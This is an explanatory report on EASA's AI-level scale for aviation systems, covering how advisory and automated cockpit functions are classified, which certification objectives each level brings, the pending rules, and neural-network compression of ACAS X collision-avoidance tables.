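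EASA's statements are consistent with this, but EASA does not announce a change of definition in any of them. When it released the proposal in June 2026, EASA called Level 2 "human-AI cooperation and collaboration", even though it was describing the contents of Issue 2. In its September paper for the aviation authorities' conference, EASA used almost the same name and mentioned teaming only as a concept from Issue 2.

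The meaning of "teaming" has shifted before. In the first issue, published in December 2021, EASA expected future systems to involve "a higher degree of collaboration and even teaming", which suggests that teaming was a step beyond collaboration. As late as November 2025, EASA's draft rules still used "Human-AI teaming" for the whole of Level 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

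If the final text keeps the narrower meaning of "teaming", Boeing's taxi system would cooperate with its crew without teaming with them. CO-01 would then need rewording, because it lists cooperation as a "level of teaming". Until EASA decides which meaning applies, a developer can avoid confusion by using the specific term, "cooperation" or "collaboration", and stating which issue of the Concept Paper the definitions come from. A purely advisory system would have no teaming mode under either meaning.

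## How is the AI level worked out?

An AI system's level depends on what the system does for its user and how much authority the user keeps over it. The teaming mode strongly suggests the level: Level 1 for a system with no teaming mode, Level 2A for a cooperative one and Level 2B for a collaborative one. But if the developer simply copied the level from the teaming mode, any mistake in the mode would carry over to the level. A separate objective, CL-01, therefore requires the developer to classify the system and justify the result.

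### Four functions

EASA built its levels on a model that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. As EASA summarises it, people process information in four stages, and a machine can perform a function equivalent to each of them. In a diversion, the four functions look like this:

- Acquiring information means sensing and registering data, such as weather reports and fuel readings.
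- Analysing information involves working memory and inference, for example to predict how much fuel will be left at each airport.
- Deciding means selecting one of several alternatives, here the airport.
- Acting means carrying out the choice by changing the aircraft's route.

Each function can be automated to a different degree, so a machine might collect all the information but leave the choices to a person. HARVIS, a later research project, used the model to develop a detailed scale with steps labelled A0 to D8. It also distinguished automation that supports a person from automation that performs the function alone.

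EASA adopted this distinction but not the detailed steps. In the first issue of its Concept Paper, EASA explained that its levels classify how people use AI-based systems and are not a scale of automation. Such a detailed scale would also be hard to apply consistently across the cockpits, control towers and maintenance hangars that the levels must cover.

### Adding the user's authority

Issue 2 has six levels. The examples for 1B to 3A come from EASA, and those for 1A and 3B are invented.

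| AI level | What the system contributes | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Support for acquiring or analysing information | Full | Sorting weather reports by age |
| 1B: human assistance | Support for the user's decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action | Full | Configuring the aircraft for an approach |
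| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial | Virtual co-pilot |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting | A fleet of drones under one operator, who can end a flight after an alert |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | Not applicable | A drone that nobody monitors |

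Level 1A covers any improvement to the information the user receives, including sorting, predicting and combining data. Level 1B begins when the system helps the user choose a course of action. A list of airports in order of distance would be 1A, while a list in order of suitability would be 1B, because the order amounts to a recommendation. A system can leave out some options, or make only one suggestion, and still be at 1B.

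For the higher levels, EASA defines four terms by what the user can do about the system's decisions and actions:

- *Directed*: the user can actively monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
- *Supervised*: the user can actively monitor the tasks and intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions and carries out some actions with relative independence. User and system maintain a shared situation awareness.
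- *Safeguarded*: the user oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions if safety or security requires it.
- *Non-supervised*: no user takes part in the operation, so nobody can override the system.

Levels 1A, 1B and 2A all leave the user with full authority, so they differ only in the system's function. At 2A and above, the system can always decide and act, so the levels differ only in authority. A dispute over whether a system is 1B or 2A is therefore about which tasks the user and the system each perform, while a dispute over 2A or 2B is about how independently the system may decide.

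#### Can a machine decide while the pilot has full authority?

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. In one of its Level 2A examples, a system reaches decision height, the point on an approach where the crew must either land or go around, and continues the automatic landing without first getting the crew's approval. EASA assigns full authority to the pilot, who can still go around, but by EASA's definition the system seems to have some authority too.

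EASA explained full authority better in the draft of Issue 2 than in the final text, describing it as a situation in which the user keeps full control, monitors actively and can override any decision or action. On this view, a pilot's choice not to override a decision is equivalent to approving it.

That is reasonable only if the pilot has time to use the veto. If a system decides and acts within half a second, the pilot can't cross-check the decision, and the word "directed" no longer fits. Level 2B also requires the user to be able to intervene in every action, so on a strict reading such a system would belong at Level 3A, for which Issue 2 has no objectives. A developer who claims 2A should state in the ConOps how many seconds the pilot has and what the pilot can see in that time.

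### Objective CL-01 as a procedure

EASA presents its guidance on CL-01 as a set of considerations, but a developer can follow them as steps:

1. Take the high-level tasks that each end user performs with the system, as listed under CO-02.
2. Leave out any task that people perform alone or that belongs to a system or subsystem without machine learning.
3. Match each remaining task to a level in the table.
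4. Take the highest of these levels, considering the system's full capability.
5. If there is doubt between two levels, take the higher one.
6. Record the reasons.

For the invented diversion adviser, the first three steps might produce this:

| Task during a diversion | Who or what performs it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow conditions at nearby airports | Crew, with the model's predictions | 1A |
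| Choose a diversion airport | Captain, with the model's ranked list | 1B |
| Calculate the landing distance | Conventional performance software | Left out |
| Brief the cabin crew | Captain alone | Left out |
| Fly to the airport | Crew, with a conventional autopilot | Left out |

The highest result is 1B, so the whole adviser is a Level 1B system. If the manufacturer then adds a function in which the model selects the flap settings and speeds for the approach and applies them while the crew watch, that function is at Level 2A. The whole adviser then moves to Level 2A, even though the list of airports has not changed.

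An airline probably can't bring the level back down by leaving the new function switched off, because the classification covers everything the system can do. The manufacturer might be able to keep the list at 1B by building the approach function as a separate system. It would then have to show that the two are separate, which would be difficult if they shared a model or a display.

Because the task with the highest level sets the level for the whole system, dividing the work too finely can raise the result. The radio readback in Boeing's taxi system would by itself suggest 2B, but EASA lists the whole system as cooperative, which means 2A. Both can be right if the readback is only part of a larger task, taxiing to the runway, over which the crew have full authority. A developer who listed "read back the clearance" as a separate high-level task would get 2B for the same system.

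### Why the level stays the same in flight

EASA derives the AI level from the highest capability that the system offers, so the level stays the same even when the amount of automation changes from one phase of flight to the next. On an airliner, for example, the pilots may take off by hand, engage the autopilot in the climb and disconnect it again before landing. A scale of automation and the allocation pattern in the ConOps can both reflect these changes.

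The level helps determine which of the Concept Paper's objectives the developer has to meet before the system enters service. Suppose the adviser can configure the aircraft automatically below 10,000 feet but only lists airports in cruise. Its developer still has to show that pilots can follow the automatic configuration and stop it, and can't provide that evidence for only part of a flight.

A fault doesn't lower the level either. If the automatic function fails and only the list remains, the crew have less help than usual, but the system is still at 2A. The level is therefore a poor guide to what the crew are dealing with at a given moment. That information belongs in the operational scenarios, which EASA expects to include degraded modes, when the system is not performing as it should.

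### Three systems classified

#### The radio-frequency suggestion

EASA uses the radio-frequency system as an example of Level 1B. The pilot can only accept or amend the suggested frequency, and EASA counts this choice as a decision.

Extracting the frequency from the controller's speech would by itself fit Level 1A, since it only involves acquiring and analysing information. The system reaches Level 1B because it then proposes an action, tuning the radio to that frequency. If it only displayed a transcript of the controller's message and left the pilot to find the frequency, it would be Level 1A.

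#### Visual landing guidance

Daedalean's camera-based landing guidance is harder to place.

The 2021 issue of the Concept Paper supports Level 1A. In it, EASA stated that a pilot who follows a predefined route or lands the aircraft is carrying out a predefined task, not making a decision. The crew have already chosen the runway, so the guidance only gives them better information about where it is.

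But an approach includes at least one decision, whether to land or go around. If pilots rely on the guidance to make that decision, the system supports decision-making and belongs at 1B. EASA also omitted its sentence about landing from the corresponding passage in Issue 2, which weakens the argument for 1A. Because a case can be made for either level, the rule about doubt points to 1B.

The level would change again if the manufacturer connected the guidance to the autopilot. A system that steered the aircraft to the runway while the pilot monitored it and could take over would be Level 2A, even if the neural network were the same.

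#### FOR-DEC AI

Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI helps pilots organise information, which is a Level 1A function. It also helps them compare options, which supports a decision, so the system as a whole would be at Level 1B.

This result is provisional, because AVweb's article gives no official level and describes the system only briefly. If FOR-DEC AI can also carry out the option that the crew choose, it may belong at 2A. If it contains no machine learning, it has no AI level under Issue 2. Proposed Issue 03 would cover at least some systems without machine learning, because it includes symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge.

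The company's statement that the pilot remains the decision-maker isn't enough to determine the AI level, because it would be true of a 1B system and also of a 2A system that waits for the pilot's decision and then carries it out.

### The boundary between 1B and 2A

Issue 2 contains three statements about automatic action that are hard to reconcile. In the overview of the levels, EASA says that the end user implements all actions at Level 1. In the detailed guidance, it says that a Level 1 system may implement actions automatically, depending on the ConOps, and that this is "not relevant to the AI Level classification". In the next paragraph, it classifies any system that automatically implements a course of actions as Level 2A, even when the user has made the decision.

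The problem appears in the more capable version of the diversion adviser, which enters the route and configures the aircraft once the captain has chosen an airport. Suppose the captain chooses Lyon and presses an "accept" button.

A developer can make a good case for level 1B because the captain compared the airports and chose one, and the software cannot decide anything. Under EASA's note, the automatic steps that follow do not affect the classification.

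A reviewer can argue equally well for 2A. EASA's example of a 2A system that acts on the user's decision is an assistant that automatically configures the aircraft for an approach, and the adviser does this too.

The table below compares four versions of the adviser. The middle column classifies them by who makes the decision, and the last column by who carries it out.

| What happens | Level if the decision counts | Level if the action counts |
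|---|---|---|
| The captain chooses an airport and enters the route by hand | 1B | 1B |
| The captain chooses; the system prepares a draft route, which the captain checks and activates | 1B | 1B or 2A |
| The captain chooses; the system enters the route, sets the altitude and configures the aircraft | 1B | 2A |
| The system chooses and starts the diversion unless the captain cancels it | 2A or higher | 2A or higher |

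Only the two middle versions are in dispute, but they are the ones a manufacturer is most likely to want. Making the captain copy a list into another computer by hand is slow and risks typing errors, and few airlines would want an aircraft that diverts by itself.

#### Can the statements be reconciled?

The rule that excludes tasks without machine learning could reconcile the statements. If conventional software enters the route, the developer could argue that the action belongs to a conventional subsystem and that only the ranked list needs a level. This would explain how automatic action can occur at Level 1. But the same argument would leave hardly any system at Level 2A, because most machine-learned systems on an aircraft will in the end act through conventional software and motors. It also fails when the system starts a diversion by itself, because then the model's output has replaced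 the captain's choice.

A more sensible test would be whether the automatic action changes how the aircraft flies. Setting flaps and speed for an approach does so at once, while a draft route has no effect until the captain activates it. EASA's examples fit this test. The agency places automatic approach configuration at 2A but treats the radio-frequency system as assistance, even in the version that passes the accepted frequency to the aircraft's electronics. EASA's guidance on the boundary doesn't state this test, though, so a developer who relied on the test would be making their own argument.

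Earlier versions of the text show how the contradiction arose. In 2021, EASA defined support to mean that the user alone makes the decision. As an example of automatic action at Level 2, it gave automatic communication with air traffic management after the pilot has validated a suggested frequency. That is very close to the function EASA now treats as assistance. The draft of Issue 2 kept the definition but replaced the example with automatic approach configuration.

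In the final text, EASA tightened the definition of support so that the user alone carries out the selected action. It also added the note that allows automatic action at Level 1, an exception broad enough to cancel the stricter definition.

The 2021 table of levels listed automatic decision-making and automatic action separately under Level 2, so a system that did either would qualify. Issue 2 joins them with "and". Read literally, the new table would require a 2A system to do both, which would support the case for 1B. But the text beside the table still includes systems that only act.

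#### What should a developer do?

Level 2A is the safe classification for the version that configures the aircraft, because two readings are possible and EASA's rule is to assume the higher level when in doubt.

A developer who wants to stay at 1B can remove most of the doubt by having the system only prepare a draft, which the captain must then activate. The captain then clearly carries out the action that matters. This takes a few seconds longer, but it gives the captain a chance to notice that the route leads to the wrong airport. Some doubt remains because preparing the draft is itself an automatic action.

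The developer should discuss the AI level with the authority before the design is final. In its paper for the aviation authorities' conference in September 2026, EASA recommended early, non-binding technical exchanges with applicants to avoid late surprises. If a system moved from 1B to 2A shortly before approval, its developer would not have planned to collect the extra evidence that 2A requires.

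### How the scale has changed since 2021

EASA has revised the scale in each version of the Concept Paper. The names of the main levels have stayed fairly stable, but the wording that defines the user's control has changed.

| Level | Issue 1 (December 2021) | Draft of Issue 2 | Issue 2 (March 2024) | Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None | AI without direct user interaction |
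| 2 | One level, "overseen and overridable" | 2A and 2B, both "overseen and overridable" | 2A "directed", 2B "supervised" | 2A cooperation, 2B collaboration |
| 3A | "Overridable" | "Supervised" | "Safeguarded" | A person steps in when alerted |
| 3B | "Non-overridable" | "Non-supervised" | "Non-supervised" | No person involved |

In 2021, EASA saw no need to divide Level 2, and its table had no column for authority. It reconsidered when it began to write detailed guidance for Level 2 systems. The draft of Issue 2 divided the level by the user's authority, which was full at 2A and partial at 2B.

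"Supervised" is the term most likely to mislead readers of an older version. In the draft, EASA used it for Level 3A, where the user steps in only when safety or security requires it. In Issue 2 it means Level 2B, where the user actively monitors the system and can intervene in every action. A supplier working from the draft and a manufacturer working from the final text could therefore use "supervised" for different AI levels.

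Level 3B has also changed in substance. It originally covered systems that people could not override, but in Issue 2 EASA defines it by the absence of an end user. A system that a pilot in the cockpit cannot override would clearly have been Level 3B in 2021. Under Issue 2 it fits neither Level 3A nor Level 3B, because a user is present but lacks the powers that go with Level 3A.

EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023 reported that the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project to cover what the existing rules don't. The draft rules of November 2025 also include the levels. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal "classifies AI systems based on their level of authority", with safety impact as an additional criterion. If the rules keep the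 levels of Issue 2, this summary is incomplete, because levels 1A, 1B and 2A don't differ in authority.

#### Level 0

Level 0 is the latest addition. In its September 2026 paper, EASA calls it "non-decisional information automation" and describes it as AI that supports the automated acquisition and analysis of information, with no direct end-user interaction and no link to decision-making.

The paper credits all four levels to the AI Roadmap 2.0, but this is doubtful because Issue 2, which EASA wrote to implement that Roadmap, refers to only three. Level 0 more likely entered the scheme with Proposed Issue 03. The blog post on that issue's opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, describes a Level 0 for "low automation" and gives the example of a system that processes sensor data but never communicates with anyone.

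A pilot-advisory system can't be at Level 0, because its purpose is to inform a pilot. But a developer might hope to use the new level for a model whose output pilots never see. For example, a neural network might remove errors from weather data before conventional software ranks the airports. According to the blog post, only direct contact with a user separates Level 0 from Level 1, so the network might qualify for Level 0. By EASA's description it probably wouldn't, because the captain's choice depends on the ranking, which depends on the cleaned data. The existing rule that the developer must classify the system as a whole also counts against Level 0, because the network is part of a system that interacts with a pilot.

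#### Would Proposed Issue 03 settle the boundary?

Proposed Issue 03 might clarify the line between 1B and 2A. According to the blog post, the boundaries between levels now depend on whether a person interacts directly with the AI, who makes the decision, and how much authority the AI has. At Level 1 the human makes every decision, and at Level 2 the AI can automatically select actions and carry them out. If Level 2 requires the AI to both select and act, the adviser with the "accept" button belongs at 1B, because the captain selects the airport.

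This is weak evidence because it comes from a summary of the foreword and introduction. The overview in Issue 2 also drew a simple line between Levels 1 and 2, and the complications appeared only in the detailed classification guidance. The proposal is also not final. Until EASA adopts a new text, the developer of an advisory system that carries out the captain's choice should plan for Level 2A unless EASA has agreed to Level 1B.

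## What does the level change in what a developer must show?

The evidence a developer must produce depends on both the AI level and the assurance level, because EASA adjusts its objectives by both. The assurance level sets how rigorously engineers must develop a component, based on how severe the effects of its failure would be. For aircraft, assurance levels run from A, where a failure could contribute to a catastrophe, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). The developer determines the AI level under objective CL-01 and the assurance level through a safety assessment under SA-01. EASA describes the AI level as "rather independent" of how critical the application is.

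Two invented systems show that the one at the lower level can have the more severe failure. In the first, a neural network estimates an airliner's speed from other sensors when ice blocks the probes that normally measure it, and the pilots see the estimate on a display. The system only supplies information, so it is at Level 1A. But if the estimate is too high, pilots flying in cloud may let the aircraft slow down until it stalls. The second system chooses and sets a temperature for each part of the cabin, while the crew watch the settings and can reverse them. It is therefore at Level 2A, although the worst it can do is make passengers uncomfortable.

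The developer of the cabin system must show more about how people work with the machine. The speed estimate requires far more evidence about the network itself, and its developer probably couldn't get it approved at present.

### The limit on severe failures

In Issue 2, EASA writes that it will at first accept only applications in which the machine-learned part contains no item at assurance level A or B. The speed estimate would almost certainly be at one of these levels. EASA says it set this limit because it has little experience of how the guidance works in operation, and because some of the hardest objectives at the highest assurance levels still lack an agreed way to show compliance.

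A developer can't easily design around this. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes give an item a lower assurance level because an independent second item would contain its failure, but EASA does not allow this for items inside the machine-learned part. The developer could instead narrow the use, for example by offering the estimate only as a cross-check on a conventional backup instrument. The ConOps would have to state this restriction, and a reviewer would want evidence that pilots who had lost their main speed display would follow it.

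The limit appears to still be in force in October 2026. Halldale's article on the draft rules quotes EASA describing them as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems", but the quote doesn't name the levels. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 covers new techniques and more autonomous systems but doesn't mention relaxing the limit. EASA has promised to revisit the limit as experience grows, so a developer whose system is classified at level B should ask EASA about it before redesigning the system.

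Suppose the diversion adviser's model overestimates how much fuel will be left at one airport. If the pilots compare its estimate with a separate fuel calculation, the error may delay them and add to their work, which could fit level C. If they have nothing to compare it with, the same error could cause the aircraft to run out of fuel before it reaches the runway. The assumptions about crew tasks and training that the developer recorded under CO-01 and CO-02 can therefore determine whether EASA will consider the system at all.

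### Which objectives begin at which AI level?

Chapter D of Issue 2 contains a table of about 130 objectives. For each assurance level, EASA marks whether the developer should meet the objective, should meet it "with independence" (someone other than the person who did the work checks it) or may choose whether to meet it. A colour code shows the lowest AI level (1A, 1B, 2A or 2B) at which the objective applies. A developer who moves up an AI level keeps all the earlier objectives and takes on new ones.

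The objectives on the ConOps and classification have to apply at every AI level, because a developer can't know the level before completing them. The many objectives on data, training and testing concern the model rather than its user, so the assurance level should matter more for them. The AI levels differ most clearly in the human-factors objectives, which make up about a third of the list.

The table below compares three of these objectives across four versions of the diversion adviser. The objectives' wording and EASA's definitions of the levels indicate at which level each objective becomes relevant, but a developer should check the colour code before planning any work.

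| Version of the adviser | EXP-12: the user can judge a decision or action from the explanation | HF-09: the system can change who has which task, or accept a change | HF-29: the user has a chance to detect their own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: sorts weather reports | No recommendation to judge; the pilot still needs each report's source and age | No shared tasks to change | Displays the airport code the pilot typed, with the airport's full name |
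| 1B: ranks airports | Gives the reasons for the ranking | The pilot always chooses and flies | Displays the aircraft mass it used for the ranking |
| 2A: also configures the aircraft | Shows the intended settings and reasons while the pilot can still stop them | The division stays as the developer defined it | Reads back the chosen airport before acting |
| 2B: can also take over the radio | Also explains why it proposes to take a task | Pilot and system can pass the radio back and forth | Also alerts the pilot who answers a call that the system has already answered |

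For EXP-12, the important step is from 1A to 1B, where the system first recommends something. A ranked list of airports needs reasons for the ranking, in addition to the accurate labels that a list of weather reports needs. At 2A, the explanation must also arrive in time, because telling the captain why the system chose a flap setting is of little use after the flaps have moved.

HF-09 concerns the ability to modify the task allocation pattern during the flight. This objective fits only 2B, because a cooperative (2A) system has a predefined pattern. For 2A, EASA notes under HF-27 that a user who departs from the predefined pattern may misunderstand what the system is doing. The developer therefore has to make clear to the pilot exactly which tasks belong to the pilot and which belong to the system.

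HF-29 matters in every version, but an undetected error becomes more serious as the level rises. Suppose a pilot enters the aircraft's mass as 57 tonnes instead of 75. Both values lie within the model's operating range of 45 to 75 tonnes. EASA suggests that the system could check the format of an entry, but this wouldn't catch the error, because 57 is as valid a number as 75. It also suggests showing the entry to the user or reading it aloud before the system acts on it. At 1B, a pilot who misses the error gets a misleading list but may still question it, whereas at 2A the system may already have set the wrong approach speed.

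#### The extra work at Level 2

If EASA classified the adviser with the "accept" button as 2A, its developer would have to do more than add displays. Under HF-01, the system needs its own representation of the situation. EASA's guidance on HF-27 adds that, at both 2A and 2B, the developer should demonstrate through user trials that this representation matches the user's situation awareness. The developer would need to recruit pilots, put them through realistic diversions and compare what they know with the data in the system. Under a literal reading of the guidance, a system that shared a pilot's mistake would pass. A useful trial would therefore include cases in which the pilot is wrong and check whether the system reveals the difference.

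EASA is also more likely to expect an additional layer of protection at a higher AI level. This could be a monitor that blocks the model's output and returns the crew to a conventional backup, or a switch that lets the pilots turn off a distracting function. Such protection can make up for gaps in explainability or in the evidence about the model's training. EASA doesn't accept it as compensation for gaps in meeting the objectives on the ConOps, classification or safety assessment, such as a ConOps that leaves out the engine-failure case.

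The biggest legal change within Level 2 is between 2A and 2B. EASA expects existing certification rules to cover systems up to 2A, with additional guidance on how to comply. For 2B, where the user gives up some authority, it anticipates new guidance, possible changes to the certification specifications, and revised operating procedures and rules for crews.

### What should the pilot be told, and when?

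Operational explainability covers the explanations given to the end user during the flight. EASA first expects the developer to determine which outputs need an explanation (EXP-10). The developer then sets the amount of detail to suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system (EXP-13). The timing of the explanation depends on how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and how it would affect the operation (EXP-15).

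#### A diversion with an hour to spare

Suppose the destination closes because of snow while the aircraft is an hour away. The adviser recommends Lyon and gives its main reasons beside the name: a long runway, little crosswind and 50 minutes of fuel left on landing. The captain doesn't need to be told why crosswind matters, but may want the forecast for Geneva, the second airport on the list, and the age of the report behind it. Under EXP-16, the user should be able to get such details on request, so they can go on a second page.

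The explanation also has to be valid (EXP-17). A ranking can be good even when the reason shown beside it is false. Suppose the display gives Lyon's runway length as the main reason, but the model ranked it first because of the wind. If the wind changes, the explanation gives the captain no reason to reconsider Lyon. The developer would have to test the explanations as well as the rankings, for example by changing one input at a time and checking whether the ranking responds as the stated reasons imply.

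EXP-04 adds an indication of confidence in the system's output, which the developer must base on measurements or a calculated uncertainty. On a list that pilots read without time pressure, this could be a range of fuel values instead of a single number. Most pilots could use "between 35 and 60 minutes" more easily than "82% confidence", because they can compare the range with the reserve they want to keep.

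#### "Climb"

A resolution advisory leaves no time for explanation, because the pilot needs the direction and rate of the manoeuvre immediately. A sentence about the other aircraft's path would delay the response. Pilots have to get most of the explanation before the flight, in training on how the system chooses its advisories and when it can't give one. They can get the rest afterwards from the recorded data.

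EXP-12 appears to conflict with this, since the pilot should be able to assess whether the advice is appropriate. But EASA adds the words "as expected", and the pilot's only reason not to comply at once is danger to the aircraft. So the in-flight explanation only has to help the pilot recognise that danger. Clearly displaying the required climb rate next to the aircraft's actual climb rate and speed may be enough to show that the aircraft can't safely comply.

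A confidence figure would probably do harm here. If the display read "Climb, 70%", the pilot would have to decide on the spot whether 70% was enough. A better design would apply a threshold that the developer had tested in advance and tell the crew when the advisory function was unavailable. This would make EXP-18 important, because it says the crew's training should include what to do when the system detects conditions outside its ODD or has too little confidence in its output. EXP-19 covers the corresponding in-flight message, which has to reach the user early enough for corrective action.

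### The draft rules on AI trustworthiness

None of these objectives is binding yet. EASA is turning them into rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, link it to the requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which cover areas such as risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 of the Act amends EASA's founding regulation so that aviation rules take these requirements into account.

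EASA first planned a binding set of rules for all of aviation, called Part-AI. EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025), from a November meeting with member state representatives, report that it had cancelled this plan. It now relies on "detailed specifications", which it calls a soft-law approach. EASA aims to connect aviation with the AI Act using existing certification and oversight processes, so that manufacturers don't have to comply with the Act separately.

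EASA published the specifications for comment on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the US Federal Aviation Administration, Amazon, Boeing, Thales and the simulator company CAE among members of the group that helped develop them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the purpose of the specifications as preparing for requirements on "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. The specifications therefore cover an advisory system.

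#### Levels and human oversight

The proposal keeps the two scales, one for authority and one for safety impact. According to EASA's comments to Halldale, developers would also have to define measurable performance indicators and monitor the system in service. They could train a new version of the model on the ground and introduce it through a controlled change, but the model could not keep learning in flight.

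EASA expects the design and explanations to help operators understand the system's limitations and intervene safely, as part of human oversight. In the November 2025 slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller compares the ethics objectives of Issue 2 with the AI Act's articles, including Article 14 on human oversight. The slides also move over-reliance from the ethics to the human-factors objectives.

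Treating over-reliance as a human-factors objective would be an improvement. ET-02 in Issue 2 requires a developer to ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance", which no experiment could establish. Under a human-factors objective, a developer could measure over-reliance in a simulator, for instance by counting how often crews accept a bad airport at the top of the list. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. For an advisory system, this means testing the captain's final choice under the workload of a real emergency.

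#### Comments and the second proposal

The three-month consultation closed in February 2026. In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, cautions against rules that could seem to give AI systems operational authority. At the November meeting, Cyprus had raised the more practical concern that the technology might overtake the rules by 2027. EASA replied that it was trying to speed up the process and was issuing special conditions in the meantime. AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the draft, so the final wording was still open then.

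When the consultation opened, Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general specifications with the existing regulations for each part of aviation. The minutes list airworthiness, drones and air traffic management as the areas covered by Article 108, and describe EASA's efforts to add others. A diversion adviser falls under airworthiness because it is aircraft equipment, but the airline's training for it falls under air operations, which the minutes do not list. Until air operations is added, the developer's assumptions about training depend on existing operating rules, which already require airlines to identify and manage the risks of changes such as introducing the adviser.

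The second proposal had probably not appeared by early September 2026. EASA's conference paper from that month lists NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 among the agency's recent work, but no second proposal. The first proposal is also unfinished, so a developer applying in late 2026 can't count on final rules being in place before approval.

### The first approvals and the missing standard

Dubois's *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* reported in October 2024 that EASA's AI programme manager thought the agency's framework would allow certification of a Level 1 system in 2025. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named two candidates for the following 12 months: a system that warns the crew when the aircraft may overrun the runway and one that detects other aircraft.

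There is no clear evidence that EASA has certified the traffic-detection system. Its September 2026 paper describes AI assistance for aircrew as something the industry is exploring, and names no approved product. The paper is not a list of certified products, so the omission proves little by itself. But EASA was explaining its approach to other authorities and would have had good reason to mention a first certification.

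A traffic detector is a sensible first candidate because it can have a low AI level and moderate failure effects. It belongs at Level 1A if it only shows where another aircraft is. If it misses an aircraft, the pilots are no worse off than without it, provided they keep looking out of the window as carefully as before, so the safety case would need evidence that they do.

In Issue 2, EASA wrote that current technology may be enough for Level 2A and that it anticipated no changes to the certification rules for that level. Halldale quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, as saying that EASA expects no approval of Level 2 systems before 2035, but this reported expectation is not a formal barrier.

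The industry standard that could supply some of the missing methods is also unsettled. A joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, which write technical standards for aviation, has been developing it as ED-324 and ARP6983. In March 2024, EASA described the standard as still in progress and planned to use such work to complete its guidance on showing compliance. Waller's slides of November 2025 still list the working group among EASA's partners, and the September 2026 paper does not mention a finished standard. A developer should check the standard's status with EUROCAE or SAE before basing a certification plan on a draft.

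For now, a developer has to agree on the methods with EASA for each project. EASA can use the objectives of Issue 2 to write special conditions for a particular aircraft, and it can record open questions in certification review items, which are documents that track how the applicant and the agency resolve them.

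## What does a complete concept of operations look like for a collision-advisory system?

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center have applied EASA's first objectives to pyCASX, a research system written in Python that detects an impending collision and tells the pilot how to avoid it. It runs with the FlightGear flight simulator. Their preprint, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, appeared in November 2025, and the journal *Aerospace* published a revised version in February 2026. The case study covers most of what a ConOps needs, but a developer would have to fill several gaps before showing it to EASA.

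### How does a collision avoidance system choose an advisory?

Most airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System, which tells pilots to climb, descend or keep within a vertical limit. ACAS X is the family of systems that could succeed it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) describes two members: ACAS Xa, a drop-in replacement for TCAS II, and ACAS Xu, which is for unmanned aircraft and can also advise turns.

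The designers of ACAS X do most of the calculation before any aircraft flies. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which each action leads to the next situation with a known probability. Bad outcomes have a cost, with a near collision costing far more than an unnecessary alert. For each situation *s* and advisory *a*, a computer works out the expected total cost:

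Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

The first term is the immediate cost of the advisory. The sum covers every situation *s′* that could come next, weighted by its probability *P*, on the assumption that the system will choose the lowest-cost advisory *a′* from then on. The results go into a table.

In flight, the system only has to look up the advisory. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) explain how ACAS Xu does this. The system measures the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they lose vertical separation. It rounds these values to the nearest grid point, reads the scores for that point and issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost. For horizontal conflicts, the five possible advisories are clear of conflict, weak left,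 weak right, strong left and strong right.

The scores also depend on the advisory already in force, so the system uses five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table holds five scores for each of about 90 million situations, for a total of more than two billion numbers across the tables.

### Why compress the tables with neural networks?

According to Christensen and colleagues, the original calculation for ACAS X produces hundreds of gigabytes of data, far too much for current cockpit computers. Even after engineers thinned out the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, it still took more than 2 gigabytes. Recent versions of one widely used flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory.

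*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) found that neural networks trained to reproduce the table of scores used less memory and performed as well as the original table in simulated encounters.

Boniol and colleagues obtained a less reassuring result when they compared networks with the table point by point. They tested five of the 45 networks in the most widely used research version. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 per cent of cases where it gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of cases where it called for a manoeuvre.

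Both findings can be right. A network that advises a weak left turn instead of a strong one counts as wrong in a point-by-point comparison, but the aircraft may still miss each other. Simulated encounters better measure how often aircraft would collide. But if the table is the system's specification, a reviewer will want to know about every point where the network differs from it.

A "Safety Net" removes these departures. Engineers compare the network with the table at every grid point and, wherever the network is wrong, store the correct advisory in a list. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it. The best networks that Christensen and colleagues tested were right for at least 97 per cent of the data, so the list stayed small enough for the whole system to fit on existing hardware.

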